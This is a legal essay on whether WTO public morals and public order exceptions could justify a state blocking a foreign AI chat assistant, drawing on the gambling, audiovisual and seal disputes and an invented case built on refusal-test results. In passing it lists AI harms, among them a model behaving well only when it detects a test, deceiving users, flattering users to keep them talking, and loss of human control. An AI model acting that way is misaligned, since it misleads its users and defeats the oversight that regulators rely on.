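# Public Morals Exceptions in Trade Law as a Basis for Blocking Unsafe Foreign AI Services

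## How trade law judges a ban, and the three leading disputes

The public morals exception in the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements allows a government to restrict trade when the restriction is necessary to protect its society's standards of right and wrong. Governments have relied on it in disputes over online betting, imported books and films, and seal products. A government may also want to keep a foreign AI model off its market because the model gives dangerous help or does not behave as its developer intended. Such a ban can break the government's commitments to its trading partners, and whether the exception would excuse it is an open question. No WTO panel (a first-instance tribunal) has ruled on a ban of an AI model, so any answer has to be argued from cases on other subjects.

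### The agreements and the tribunals

The WTO's Members are the states and customs territories that have accepted its agreements. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Both require most-favoured-nation treatment, under which a Member may not treat another Member's goods or services worse than like ones from any other country. Both also require national treatment, which forbids treating foreign goods or services worse than like domestic ones. The GATS adds a duty of market access, under which a Member that has opened a service sector may not cap supply there, for instance by limiting the number of suppliers.

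A government's duties on trade in services depend largely on what it has promised. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, most-favoured-nation treatment is one of the few duties that apply to services generally, while market access and national treatment apply only in sectors where a Member has made a commitment. Members record these commitments in a schedule, which lists the sectors they open to foreign suppliers and the conditions they attach. A government that promised nothing in a sector therefore has less to justify when it shuts out a foreign supplier.

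Only governments can bring a case, so a company whose service a foreign state has blocked has to persuade its own government to complain. That government asks for consultations, and if the talks fail it can ask for a panel, which hears the evidence and writes a report. Either side can appeal points of law to the Appellate Body, but that body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A report takes effect when the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all Members sit, adopts it. The three leading rulings on public morals date from when the Appellate Body could still hear appeals.

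### Who has to prove what

The complaining government must first prove to the tribunal that a particular measure breaches a particular duty. If it cannot, the case ends, and the defending government does not have to justify the measure on moral grounds. Otherwise, the defending government may plead an exception, which it must then prove.

Both burdens affected the dispute between Antigua and Barbuda and the United States over remote betting. The appeal report, the WTO's *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005), is the fullest account of how these burdens work for services. Antigua had challenged the "total prohibition" on cross-border betting as a single measure. The Appellate Body rejected this approach because the prohibition was the combined effect of many separate laws. It also found that the panel should not have ruled on eight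 US state laws, since Antigua had not made an initial case against them, which left three federal statutes. A complaint about an AI ban would similarly need to name the order or statute that blocks the service and show what it does.

The defending government must plead the exception and support it with evidence and argument. A panel may then develop its own reasoning, but it may not construct a defence that the government never made or a rebuttal that the complainant never made. The WTO's Appellate Body has also held that good faith and due process oblige a government to set out its defence promptly and clearly. The United States did not mention the exceptions until its second written submission, on 9 January 2004, seventeen days before the second hearing. The Appellate Body allowed this because Antigua had not objected to the timing and conceded that it had been able to respond.

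The defence has two tiers. The tribunal first asks whether the measure falls under one of the grounds listed in the exceptions article. For public morals, the government must have designed the measure to protect them, and the measure must be necessary for doing so. A measure that passes is only provisionally justified. The tribunal then turns to the article's opening clause, which trade lawyers call the chapeau, and examines how the government applies the measure, in particular whether it discriminates without good reason. Panels normally stop once a defence has failed on the listed ground, but they are free to continue. The gambling panel continued, so the Appellate Body had the findings it needed on the opening clause when it overturned the panel's view on necessity.

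The defending government must first make a *prima facie* case that its ban is necessary, meaning enough evidence and argument to succeed if the complainant does not answer. It does not have to identify every milder measure and show that each would fail, which the Appellate Body called an "impracticable and, indeed, often impossible burden". But if the complainant names a specific alternative, the government must show why that alternative is not reasonably available to it, given how far it has chosen to reduce the harm. The government must also make its case under the opening clause before the complainant needs to rebut it.

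A government that fails to prove its defence loses, even if no tribunal has found the defence false. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)*, recount that the United States later argued that the Appellate Body had found no violation, only a failure to prove that its measures were justified. The United States therefore claimed that it had nothing to change and needed only to supply the missing proof. A second panel, which Antigua had requested to check compliance, rejected this argument in March 2007. A panel would probably also reject it from a state that banned an AI model first and hoped to gather its evidence after losing.

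### The words of the exceptions

GATT Article XX(a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals". The equivalent for services, GATS Article XIV(a) in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, is wider because it also covers measures necessary "to maintain public order". The panel in the gambling dispute took public morals to mean a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong conduct, whether it maintains them itself or others do so on its behalf. It took public order to mean the preservation of a society's fundamental interests, as reflected in its public policy and law.

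Under footnote 5 to the GATS article, a government may invoke public order only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to "one of the fundamental interests of society". The footnote mentions only public order, so on its wording a government that relies on morals does not have to meet that threshold. A state defending a ban on an online AI service could plead both grounds. If the product counted as a good, the state could plead only morals under paragraph (a).

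Both articles open with nearly the same clause. Under the GATS version, a government may not apply its measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail" or use it as "a disguised restriction on trade in services"; the GATT version refers to international trade instead. If a measure meets these conditions and fits a listed ground, the government may adopt it even if it would otherwise breach the agreement.

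Rulings about goods can guide a case about services because the two exceptions are worded so similarly. In the gambling dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body treated earlier decisions under GATT Article XX as relevant to GATS Article XIV. *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute* (Serpin, 2016) notes that the reverse has also happened, when the panel in the dispute over Chinese imports took the meaning of public morals from the gambling case and applied it under the GATT.

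The drafting history does little to clarify the public morals exception. According to Serpin, the exception first appeared in 1945 and stayed in later drafts, but the drafters attached no explanation, and no government used it to defend a measure in a dispute for nearly sixty years. Nearly everything lawyers can now say about its meaning comes from rulings since 2004.

### Three disputes

*US–Gambling* began in March 2003, when Antigua and Barbuda complained about US laws that kept its betting sites from serving American customers. Antigua is a small Caribbean state whose economy had by then come to depend largely on internet gambling. The US schedule did not mention betting, but it promised full market access for "other recreational services (except sporting)", and both the panel and the Appellate Body read that entry as covering it. Three federal statutes, the Wire Act, the Travel Act and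 the Illegal Gambling Business Act, therefore broke the market access commitment. The United States replied that remote betting invites organised crime, money laundering and fraud, and harms children and compulsive gamblers. In November 2004 the panel agreed that these were matters of public morals or public order, but held that the bans were not necessary because the United States had refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this in April 2005 and found the bans necessary. The defence still failed under the exception's opening clause, because the United States had not shown that its prohibitions applied to foreign and domestic suppliers alike. Another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American firms take remote bets on horse races. According to *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, from the Office of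 the US Trade Representative, an arbitrator in December 2007 put Antigua's loss at US$21 million a year and allowed it to seek permission to suspend intellectual property obligations up to that amount. The Office still lists the case as pending.

*China–Audiovisual* concerned who may import foreign cultural goods into China. In April 2007 the United States complained that China reserved the right to import films, home video, sound recordings and publications for enterprises that the state had designated and wholly or partly owned, as USTR's *Measures Affecting Trading Rights and Distribution Services for Certain Publications* describes. *WTO Rules Against Chinese Trade Restrictions on Books, DVDs, Music, and Films*, by the CECC, a US government commission on China, also lists newspapers and ringtones among the products affected. The restrictions broke promises about the right to trade that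 China had made when it joined the WTO. China answered that it had to review the content of foreign cultural goods because some of it might collide with important values in Chinese society, and Serpin points out that the United States did not dispute that such material could do harm there. In December 2009 the Appellate Body allowed China to plead GATT Article XX(a) but held that it had not shown its rules to be necessary, because at least one alternative proposed by the United States was reasonably available (WTO, *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*, 2009). The defence therefore failed before the opening clause of Article XX came into play. China could still turn away films or books it found objectionable, but it could not justify restricting who might import them. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the report on 19 January 2010. Qin, a law professor at Wayne State University,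 thought that compliance would require China to restructure its censorship regime, which it was apparently not prepared to do.

*EC–Seal Products* concerned a ban on importing and selling seal products, which the European Union adopted in 2009 after public anger at the way hunters kill seals. The ban had exceptions, including for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and for hunts that serve to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway, which both have large sealing industries, complained. They argued that the public's concerns about seals were not moral ones, and that labels showing whether a hunt had met welfare standards would restrict trade less. According to the WTO's one-page case summary, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), the indigenous exception breached most-favoured-nation treatment because it gave seal products from Greenland market access that Canadian and Norwegian products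 did not have. The marine management exception breached national treatment because it favoured domestic products. In May 2014 the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the regime was necessary to protect public morals, a finding that Conconi and Voon (2015) describe as provisional. The defence still failed, because the EU could not show that its rules, above all the indigenous exception, satisfied the opening clause. The European Commission nevertheless welcomed the result, telling Agence Europe, in *WTO rejects Canada Norway appeal on seal embargo*, that the WTO had confirmed the EU's right to ban seal products on moral grounds and had criticised only the design and operation of the Inuit exception.

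The EU and the United States both persuaded the Appellate Body that their bans were necessary, but lost because of an exemption or a gap in their own law. A government can, at least in principle, fix such a defect and keep the ban. China had a more fundamental problem, because a less restrictive measure would have served its purpose.

Governments that invoke the general exceptions usually lose. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted 48 attempts to use the exceptions in the two agreements and found that only two had succeeded. His employer, Public Citizen, is a US consumer advocacy group, and the paper is openly critical of how trade tribunals treat these defences. The count covers every ground in the two articles, including health and the enforcement of other laws, so it is not a success rate for public morals. It also does not separate defences that failed on their substance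 from those that failed on a flaw the government could fix. I would not use it to estimate an AI ban's chances.

### An invented case

Governments have already blocked some AI services, but an invented case keeps the facts fixed while the legal questions change. Suppose State A and State B are both Members, and a company in B supplies an online chat assistant to users in A. A's regulator sends the assistant 200 requests for dangerous help, and it complies with 30, or 15%. State A blocks it. In the same test, an assistant from a company in A complies with 24 of 200 requests, or 12%, and stays on sale.

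Nothing in the case law matches these facts, so both governments would have to argue from rulings on other products and services. The WTO (2026) publishes one-page summaries of every panel report up to the end of 2025. Of the three leading disputes, *US–Gambling* is the closest because it also concerned a service delivered over the internet. Irwin and Weiler describe it as the first WTO case to deal with the internet and electronic commerce.

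B's government would begin by identifying the blocking order and the duty it says the order breaks. At this stage A would gain little by arguing that the assistant is dangerous, because that argument belongs to the defence. It would help A to show that its schedule contains no relevant commitment, or that its commitments can be read to exclude chat assistants.

If B proved a breach, A would need to plead GATS Article XIV(a) early and give the panel its test results and evidence of the moral standard or fundamental interest it meant to protect. It could plead both public morals and public order. B might then propose a less trade-restrictive measure, and A would have to explain why that measure was not reasonably available or would leave more risk than A accepts.

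The domestic assistant would cause A trouble even if all of this went well. The United States lost over a statute that merely appeared to favour its own firms, whereas A's difference in treatment is plain and rests on six requests out of 200.

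## Whether blocking a foreign AI service breaks a trade commitment

In the hypothetical case, State B must first identify a trade obligation that State A violated by blocking the chat assistant. This is difficult because negotiators drafted most of the relevant commitments in the early 1990s.

### Good or service

*Covered or Not Covered* (Zhang, 2015), a paper by a WTO staff member, explains that the GATS defines trade in services by four modes of supply but does not define a service. Mode 1 is supply from one country into another, mode 2 is supply to consumers who go abroad, mode 3 is supply through a local office or branch, and mode 4 is supply by workers who travel to the customer. A chatbot that runs on servers in State B and answers users in State A fits mode 1, as Antigua's betting sites did.

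The GATS never mentions AI, but the legal scholar Anupam Chander argues that it applies to any government measure "affecting trade in services", whatever technology the supplier uses. He answers the objection that AI is only a method of doing things by pointing out that governments also regulate how accountants and engineers work, because the quality of a service is often hard to see in the result.

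A developer may also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. This is also a cross-border service, but the customer is usually a business that builds the model into its own product. Under the WTO's scheduling guidelines, a state that opens one sector does not automatically have to let foreign suppliers provide input services that it has not opened. But Chander thinks a state that has opened medical diagnosis could not require a foreign diagnostic company to use domestic AI, because such conditions would leave little of the original commitment.

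Open-weight models are harder to classify. Once a user has downloaded the trained parameters, the developer supplies nothing further, so the transaction looks more like the sale of a product, although nothing physical has crossed a border. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls the legal classification of generative AI unresolved but argues that treating it as a good in every case is untenable. If State A blocked both the assistant's website and the download of its weights, State B could bring an ordinary GATS claim about the website, but the two governments might first have to argue about which agreement covers the download.

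The GATT probably applies when a model is built into a toy or a car. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Soprana 2022), a doctoral thesis on AI and trade law, gives the example of a self-driving taxi, which does a driver's job but is still a physical product. The GATT generally prohibits import bans, so even a state that had opened no service sectors would need an exception to keep out a foreign talking toy.

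The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade could also apply to the toy. It covers goods, so a chatbot that users reach only online falls outside it. Its main rules concern technical regulations, which are mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or how it is made. A rule that every toy with a built-in chatbot must refuse certain requests would probably qualify. An order against one company's toy less clearly qualifies, because it does not set a characteristic that products must have, and in *EC–Seal Products* the Appellate Body overturned a finding that the EU's seal regime was a technical regulation. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a World Trade Institute working paper, examines the AI-related notifications and trade concerns that governments have begun to bring to the agreement's committee.

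### A list from 1991

B has to find the heading in A's schedule that covers an online assistant. Zhang reports that almost all members structured their schedules around W/120, an optional list that the GATT Secretariat circulated in July 1991. It has 12 categories and more than 150 subsectors, most of them tied to codes in the Central Product Classification (CPC), which the United Nations wrote for trade statistics. The UN has revised its codes several times since 1991, but W/120 has not changed. Neither W/120 nor the 1991 codes mention search engines, social media or AI.

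A foreign AI service must be classified under a single sector. In the gambling dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a service cannot fall within two sectors, because a government might have opened one and kept the other closed.

The heading most useful to B is "data processing services" (CPC 843), which belongs to computer and related services. At least 77 countries have made commitments on it. Soprana thinks it could cover AI sold as a service in its own right, since such systems process large amounts of data and calculate probabilities. W/120 also lists the same code under telecommunications, and some Members have made inconsistent commitments in the two places. Soprana would choose the computer heading because AI is characterized by calculation rather than the transmission of signals.

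If A has opened data processing but not medicine or insurance, it would rather classify an AI service by its use. In Chander's first hypothetical, a country bars unlicensed medical diagnosis and, having no procedure for licensing an AI, treats the rule as a bar on all AI diagnosis. A foreign company wants to offer a phone app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Under the UN's rules, the more specific of two descriptions takes priority, and a combined service is classified by the part that gives it its essential character. Chander concludes that the app is a health service. A country that had opened only data processing would probably have to admit the company's data processing but not its diagnoses. Soprana would likewise classify automated credit decisions as lending.

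The panel in *China–Electronic Payment Services*, a US complaint about card payments, was less sure that the specificity rule could settle such questions. It treated payment processing as an "integrated service" whose parts a company could also sell separately, and looked for the heading that described the whole service. Chander expects this method to give much the same answer for the diagnostic app.

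A general chat assistant has many uses, and a single conversation may include a cover letter, computer code and a question about a rash. Zhang describes a similar difficulty in classifying online games, which might fall under computer services, telecommunications, entertainment or audiovisual services, or under no existing category. Even if everyone agreed to classify by main use, it is not clear whether the producer, the consumer or the regulator should decide what the main use is. Peng, in *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, finds that Google's search engine does not fit any of the 1991 descriptions perfectly either.

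Data processing still seems the best heading for B's assistant, because no professional sector describes the whole product and A's order blocks all of it, not just the medical answers. A could reply that the heading was meant for firms that tabulated their customers' records and doesn't cover a conversational assistant.

Classifying an AI service by its use can hurt B even where A has opened the relevant sector. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that governments often tie commitments on medicine, law and accounting to certification or legal personhood. An AI system may be unable to meet either condition.

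### Old promises and new technology

A might also argue that it cannot have promised to admit a product that nobody was selling when it wrote its schedule. China made this argument in *China–Audiovisual*. It had opened "sound recording distribution services" to joint ventures with foreign partners, but its rules kept foreign-invested companies from distributing music online. As Peng recounts, China said that its promise concerned physical copies, that online music services had started there only in the early 2000s, and that extending the promise would take new negotiations. The United States answered that the internet was just a new way to deliver an existing service.

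The Appellate Body sided with the United States. It reasoned that schedules contain continuing obligations of indefinite duration, and that China had used generic terms whose content may "change over time". China's commitment could therefore cover electronic distribution whether or not it had been feasible when China joined the WTO. The gambling panel had applied a similar principle to remote supply, which trade lawyers call technological neutrality. Under this principle, a full commitment on mode 1 covers every means of delivery, including the internet, unless otherwise specified in the schedule. The Appellate Body never reviewed that part of the panel's reasoning, because the United States did not argue the point separately on appeal.

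In *Technological Neutrality*, a paper for an Indian trade research centre, Anuradha (2018) argues that this approach misreads the GATS. Because governments open only the sectors they choose to list, Anuradha thinks a tribunal should ask what a government could reasonably have foreseen when it made the commitment. Canada and Argentina, for example, placed no limits on cross-border construction services when a foreign firm could supply little more than designs and advice. If those entries now cover buildings that a foreign firm 3D-prints from abroad, both countries may have given up a power they did not know they would need. Anuradha concedes that the damage at the WTO may be limited because most Members promised little there, and worries more about the deeper commitments in free trade agreements.

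The objection has some force for AI because both rulings were about services, betting and music sales, that existed long before the internet. If B's company sold translation or scan reading, B could rely on the rulings with some confidence. If it sells a general assistant, A has a better chance of persuading a panel that the service itself is new.

WTO Members do not agree on what makes a service new. According to Soprana, the European Union and Australia have argued that technology mostly produces new ways of delivering existing services, while China has called cloud computing a new service. A 1997 note by the chairman of the responsible WTO committee mentioned three possible tests, and the result for AI differs under each. AI might be new because it is absent from the 1991 codes. It was arguably already feasible by then, because companies sold expert systems, an early kind of AI. It is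 unclear whether trade negotiators foresaw its use in services. Japan has avoided the problem in several of its trade agreements by reserving the right to restrict services that it did not recognise, or that were not technically feasible, when the agreement took effect.

### The American, European and Chinese schedules

A schedule has an entry for each mode of supply in each sector. "None" means the government keeps no limitations and has therefore made a full commitment; "Unbound" means it has made no commitment. The mode 1 entry applies to an assistant that runs abroad.

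The US schedule covers all five computer services subsectors in W/120, except airline reservation systems. If State A had the same coverage, B could classify the assistant under data processing and then turn to the mode 1 entry. When the Trump administration moved in 2020 to stop Americans from downloading TikTok and WeChat, China accused the United States of breaking its GATS commitments on computer-related services, advertising, telecommunications, audiovisual services and entertainment. China probably named five sectors because it was not certain that any one of them covered the two apps.

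In a later round of services negotiations, the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, attached to its schedule a proposed understanding of what computer services cover. It said that this understanding clarified the heading without modifying it. B could use such a document as evidence of how the EU interprets its own commitment. The gambling panel gave some weight to a US agency's guide to the US schedule, although the Appellate Body did not decide whether the panel was right to do so. The European Union's *Schedule of Specific Commitments* (2019) uses abbreviations for individual member states, so B would have to check for terms specific to the member state that issued the block.

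China has scheduled computer services too, but its entry for legal services better shows how much a model's use can matter. According to the text published by Enforcement and Compliance, a unit of the US Commerce Department, China keeps no market access limits on legal services supplied from abroad, except for the practice of Chinese law. The commitment might therefore cover a foreign AI tool that explained French contract law, but it would not cover one that advised on Chinese law.

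The WTO panel found that China had made no market access commitment on the cross-border supply of electronic card payment services. Other governments have left whole sectors out of their schedules. Some wrote "Unbound*" next to mode 1 (cross-border supply), meaning that remote supply was not technically feasible, as in the scheduling guidelines' example of hairdressing. Under the guidelines, such an entry still means no commitment even if technology later makes remote supply possible.

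A government in any of these positions owes no market access for the service and could block B's assistant without relying on the public morals exception. It could still breach its most-favoured-nation obligation if it let in a like assistant from a third country.

### When a ban counts as a quota

Even if A has opened data processing to cross-border supply without limits, B must still show that the block is one of the restrictions listed in GATS Article XVI:2. The list includes limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas" and on the total quantity of operations or output, but it does not mention bans.

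The United States relied heavily on this point in the gambling dispute. Its statutes contained no numbers, and it argued that the words "in the form of" had to mean something. It said Members had agreed to give up a few precisely defined restrictions and had kept the right to regulate in other ways. It also argued that a narrow reading would not leave prohibitions unchecked, because national treatment and the GATS rules on domestic regulation would still protect foreign suppliers.

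The WTO's Appellate Body held that a complete ban on remote supply in a sector a member has opened is a "zero quota". It reasoned that zero is a quantity, so a limit of zero has the characteristics of a number. The GATS also defines monopolies to include those that exist only "in effect", which the Appellate Body took as a sign that Article XVI:2 does not require limits to take a rigid form. The 1993 scheduling guidelines supported this reading because they described nationality requirements for suppliers as equivalent to a zero quota. The panel had added that requiring an explicit number, as the United States proposed, would lead to absurd results, since a law stating that "all foreign services are prohibited" would fall outside the article.

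A government that may not cap foreign suppliers at ten should not be able to cap them at zero, and that point is hard to answer. But the American objection is stronger when a government excludes a service because of its quality. Any safety standard limits suppliers to those that can meet it, and if every such exclusion were a zero quota, market access rules would govern much of what the law on domestic regulation now covers. The Appellate Body recognized that the line between quantitative and qualitative measures is hard to draw, and declined to draw it in the abstract.

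State A would want its order to count as a qualitative rule. The gambling ruling would fit closely if A had banned all chatbots operated from abroad. But A blocked one assistant after a test, and it could argue that foreign companies may supply any number of assistants that behave acceptably. For that argument to be convincing, A would need a published standard that applied to everyone. It has kept a domestic assistant with nearly the same score on sale, so its order looks more like a limit on the number of suppliers than a standard.

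Chander's second hypothetical is closer to the gambling case. A country bans automated decisions on insurance coverage, which mostly burdens foreign insurers because they use AI more than local firms do. The country has opened insurance only to companies with a local presence. Chander suggests that an affected insurer's home government could challenge the ban under market access, as a zero quota, and under national treatment. The market access claim has a weakness because foreign insurers could still sell policies if people made the decisions. A panel would have to accept that the country had banned a service, not just a way of providing it.

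A government might try to avoid the ruling by forbidding its residents to use a foreign model without restricting the supplier. The gambling panel found that four state laws aimed at gamblers were not market access restrictions. Antigua appealed, but the Appellate Body had already set aside the findings on state laws and did not decide the question.

### Whether safe and unsafe models are "like"

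B can also claim discrimination. It would compare its assistant with one from State A for national treatment, and with assistants from other countries for most-favoured-nation treatment. Both duties apply only to "like" services and suppliers, so if a safe model and an unsafe one are not alike, A may treat them differently without needing an exception.

The GATS does not define "like". According to Soprana, panels decide case by case and can borrow four criteria from disputes over goods: the products' properties, their end uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and official classification. The aim is to determine whether the services compete. Soprana compares AI services with services that people perform, and considers end use and consumer tastes the most helpful criteria. On end use, two chat assistants that write the same letters and answer the same questions are plainly alike.

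A's best argument comes from Canada's complaint about a French ban on asbestos. In 2001 the Appellate Body faulted the panel for leaving cancer risk out of its comparison between asbestos and substitute fibres, because the risk was relevant both to the products' physical properties and to what buyers would want. A could say that a tendency to help with dangerous requests is likewise a property of a model, and that a hospital or a school would not accept an unsafe assistant in place of a safe one.

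The analogy to asbestos is imperfect. A manufacturer that buys asbestos has to consider the danger to its workers and customers, so the danger affects its choice. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the victims are mostly people who never used it. Ordinary users may not know how a model scored in a regulator's test, and some would prefer a model that refuses less. If users switch freely between two assistants, the assistants compete, even if a regulator is worried about one of them.

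Having good reasons for treating the two differently is also not enough for A. In a dispute over bananas, the Appellate Body refused to make a measure's aims part of the test for discrimination under the GATS. Some scholars want regulation to matter more in deciding likeness, and Soprana notes that AI rules may shape what consumers think of a service. Under current law, though, safety can affect likeness only through the properties of the service or the preferences of its users. Otherwise, A must raise it under the exception.

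The wording of A's order affects who has to prove that the services are "like". A panel may presume likeness when a government distinguishes between services only by origin, and an order blocking all chatbots from State B would invite that presumption. If A instead barred every assistant that complied with more than a tenth of the test requests, B would have to prove that the assistants were like and that A treated B's worse. A would also have to remove its domestic assistant, which complied with 12% of the requests.

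Chander gives A a more respectable reason to examine foreign models closely. He calls it AI's "Kangaroo Problem", after a Volvo system for detecting large animals that at first failed to recognise kangaroos because they jump. An AI system trained in one country may make more mistakes in another, companies rush products to market, and individual users cannot gather enough data to judge them. He therefore argues that governments should insist on "locally responsible" AI. He also warns that placing heavier obligations on foreign firms than on domestic ones will attract scrutiny and need proper justification.

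His argument would help A most if A's regulator had found a real difference between the services that was specific to local conditions, such as an assistant that refused dangerous requests in English but answered them in A's own language. A three-point difference in a test of 200 requests supports A much less, and a panel would probably treat the two assistants as like services. National treatment may well be B's strongest claim on these facts, provided that A has opened the sector and has not reserved the right to favour its own suppliers.

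## Whether AI safety is a matter of public morals or public order

If State B proves that the block breaks a commitment, State A must show that it was protecting public morals or public order. Tribunals have read both terms broadly, and State A could probably fit most AI harms under one or the other. It would have more trouble justifying a block on a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend but has not yet hurt anyone.

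### What counts as a moral standard

Neither agreement defines public morals, so panels rely on the definition from *US–Gambling*, which covers standards of right and wrong conduct that a community or nation maintains or that others maintain on its behalf. According to the book chapter *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), the gambling panel added that these standards can vary "in time and space" with a society's social, cultural, ethical and religious values. The panel also thought that Members should have some room to define and apply the concept for themselves. A therefore need not show that B shares its view of what a chatbot may say.

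The gambling panel did not fully follow its own advice. Marwell (2006) points out in *Trade and Morality* that it accepted gambling as a moral issue mainly on evidence that many other countries saw it that way. He thinks this amounts to a "moral majority" threshold, and that a government should be able to prove its public morals from domestic circumstances alone. The difference matters for AI because a state that acts early has few foreign laws to cite. The panel in *EC–Seal Products* came closer to Marwell's position. It looked at animal welfare laws in other countries, including Canada and Norway, but it asked whether seal welfare was a moral issue in the European Union.

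Tribunals have since accepted public morals concerns very different from betting. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* lists a Brazilian measure to narrow the digital divide, a Colombian tariff meant to combat money laundering, the EU's concern for seals, and China's censorship of printed and digital content, although the United States had not contested that last point. Because these precedents are so varied, B would find it hard to argue that AI is the wrong kind of subject for the public morals exception.

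Herwig (2015) thinks the seal panel's definition is too empiricist because it relies too much on what a society happens to believe. She wants moral philosophy to inform the content of public morals, and her analysis suggests that binding regulation of ethical standards generally falls outside the term. That would exclude many bans, on AI or anything else. It would also require three trade panellists to tell a country that its sincerely held moral views are not really moral, and I doubt many governments would accept this from the WTO.

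### Proving that the concern exists

The seal panel asked two questions. Does the concern exist in that society? And is it a moral one by that society's own values?

On the first question, the panel began with the text of the EU's rules, which showed that the EU aimed to address public concern about seal welfare. It found the same concern in the legislative history, including a proposal in which the European Commission (2008) reported receiving a "massive number of letters and petitions" that expressed "deep indignation and repulsion". The panel found the public surveys submitted by the EU informative only "to a limited extent". A government preparing to defend an AI ban should therefore probably put more effort into its statute and parliamentary record than into opinion polls.

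On the second question, the panel returned to the legislative history and also considered other animal welfare laws from the EU and its member states, along with international instruments. The WTO Appellate Body's *European Communities* (2014) recounts that some of this evidence did not explicitly link animal welfare to morals. The evidence as a whole still satisfied the panel. A could similarly cite its laws on child protection, fraud or assisting a crime, even if none of them mentions AI.

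A panel does not have to accept the government's description of its own concern. The EU said its citizens objected to products from commercial hunts. The panel thought the evidence showed unease about seal hunts in general, and described the concern as one about inhumane hunts, whoever carried them out. It also found no support for the EU's claim that the public ranked Inuit interests above the welfare of seals. If A's parliament had debated chatbots that help people make weapons, a panel would probably not let A redescribe this as a concern about chatbots from B.

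Many AI risks, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, are too technical for most voters to have a view on, but a public morals defence could still succeed. The panel had remarked that the interests behind the EU's exceptions were not "grounded in the concerns of EU citizens", but the WTO Appellate Body did not take this to mean that a concern is valid only if it comes from citizens rather than legislators. The definition of public morals also covers standards maintained "on behalf of" a community. If A's parliament had considered the problem and explained why it was wrong to sell such a model, A could rely on that explanation, but it probably could not rely on a regulator's unpublished worries.

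Canada argued that the word "protect" required the EU to prove a risk to public morals, that the panel should have identified the exact moral standard at issue, and that the EU had to show that seal hunts were crueller than the slaughterhouses and deer hunts Europeans tolerate. The Appellate Body rejected all three arguments. It said that scientific methods of assessing risk suit the health exception but are of little help in identifying public morals. It also held that a Member may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns.

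These holdings would help A considerably. B could not defeat the moral claim merely by showing that a search engine returns the same dangerous instructions, or that A tolerates a domestic assistant that complied with 12% of the test requests. B would have to raise both facts at the later steps, where they could seriously weaken A's case.

A country may be tempted to plead public morals when the dispute is about facts. If country A bans an AI assistant from country B because it might help poisoners, people in both countries presumably agree that helping a poisoner is wrong. They may disagree about how often the assistant would do so, and about whether its answers add anything to what a poisoner could find in a library. Pleading morals lets A postpone that argument, but A will have to address it when showing that the ban was necessary.

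The strength of the record a government could produce today depends on the harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined AI rules in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and prohibitions addressed how an AI system is used nearly four times as often as what it is capable of. A typical government in the sample would thus find it easier to show that it condemns misusing AI than that it condemns releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. It could also cite strategies and guidance, but a panel might reasonably ask why it had never put its moral conviction into law.

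### The threshold for public order

A government that invokes public order must also show a genuine and serious threat to one of its society's fundamental interests. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* calls this a high threshold but expects governments to have considerable discretion in deciding which interests are fundamental. They probably have less discretion over whether the threat is genuine and serious, since that is largely a question of fact.

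For AI safety, one clear advantage of public order is that it covers threats from accidents or malfunctions for which nobody is to blame. Public morals are standards of conduct, so a government that invokes them needs to point to somebody's wrongdoing. If a model could disable a power grid through an error its developer could not have foreseen, A would struggle to call this a moral matter, but its interest in keeping the grid running is plainly fundamental.

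A would not have to choose between the two grounds. Panels have said that the two may overlap because both protect largely similar values. In the gambling dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a finding that the concerns behind the three US statutes fell within "'public morals' and/or 'public order'", without assigning organised crime to one ground and underage gambling to the other. A panel could treat the dangers of a chatbot the same way.

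### Six kinds of harm

No tribunal has considered whether any of these harms qualifies, so the classifications below are arguments from the gambling and seal rulings.

| Harm | Public morals | Public order | What State B might dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes, as a matter of consent, sexual conduct and the protection of children | Arguable, especially for images of children | Very little |
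| Encouraging minors to harm themselves | Yes, as a failure to protect children | Arguable if many children are at risk | Whether the model encourages self-harm or only discusses it |
| Manipulation | Yes, if it exploits or defrauds people | Yes, if it seriously threatens elections | Where ordinary persuasion ends |
| Help with weapons | Yes, as assistance with killing | Yes, and probably the strongest case of the six | Whether the help adds to what is already public |
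| Deceiving users | Only if people are responsible for the deception; otherwise a technical fault | Only if users depend on the model for something vital | Whether a program can be dishonest |
| Loss of human control | Yes, if a developer takes the risk recklessly | Yes, if the threat is genuine and serious | Whether the evidence goes beyond speculation |

Sexual deepfakes and harm to minors are close to the traditional meaning of public morals. The United States relied partly on the protection of children in *US–Gambling*, and the panel accepted that concern. B might answer that the person who requests the image is the wrongdoer, and that A should punish that person rather than restrict the model. But Schwab and colleagues point out that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children at all, and that the images may appear wherever the model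 is available. A developer who could have prevented them but did not is at least arguably responsible for part of the wrong. Whether A should have punished users and left the service available is a question about necessity.

Manipulation is harder to define. Advertisements, sermons and election speeches all aim to change minds, and most societies permit them. A would have a stronger case against something its law already condemns, such as deceiving elderly people into handing over their savings or lying to voters about the date of an election. Its case against an assistant that flatters users to keep them talking is more doubtful. Many people find this distasteful, but A would need evidence that its society considers it wrong.

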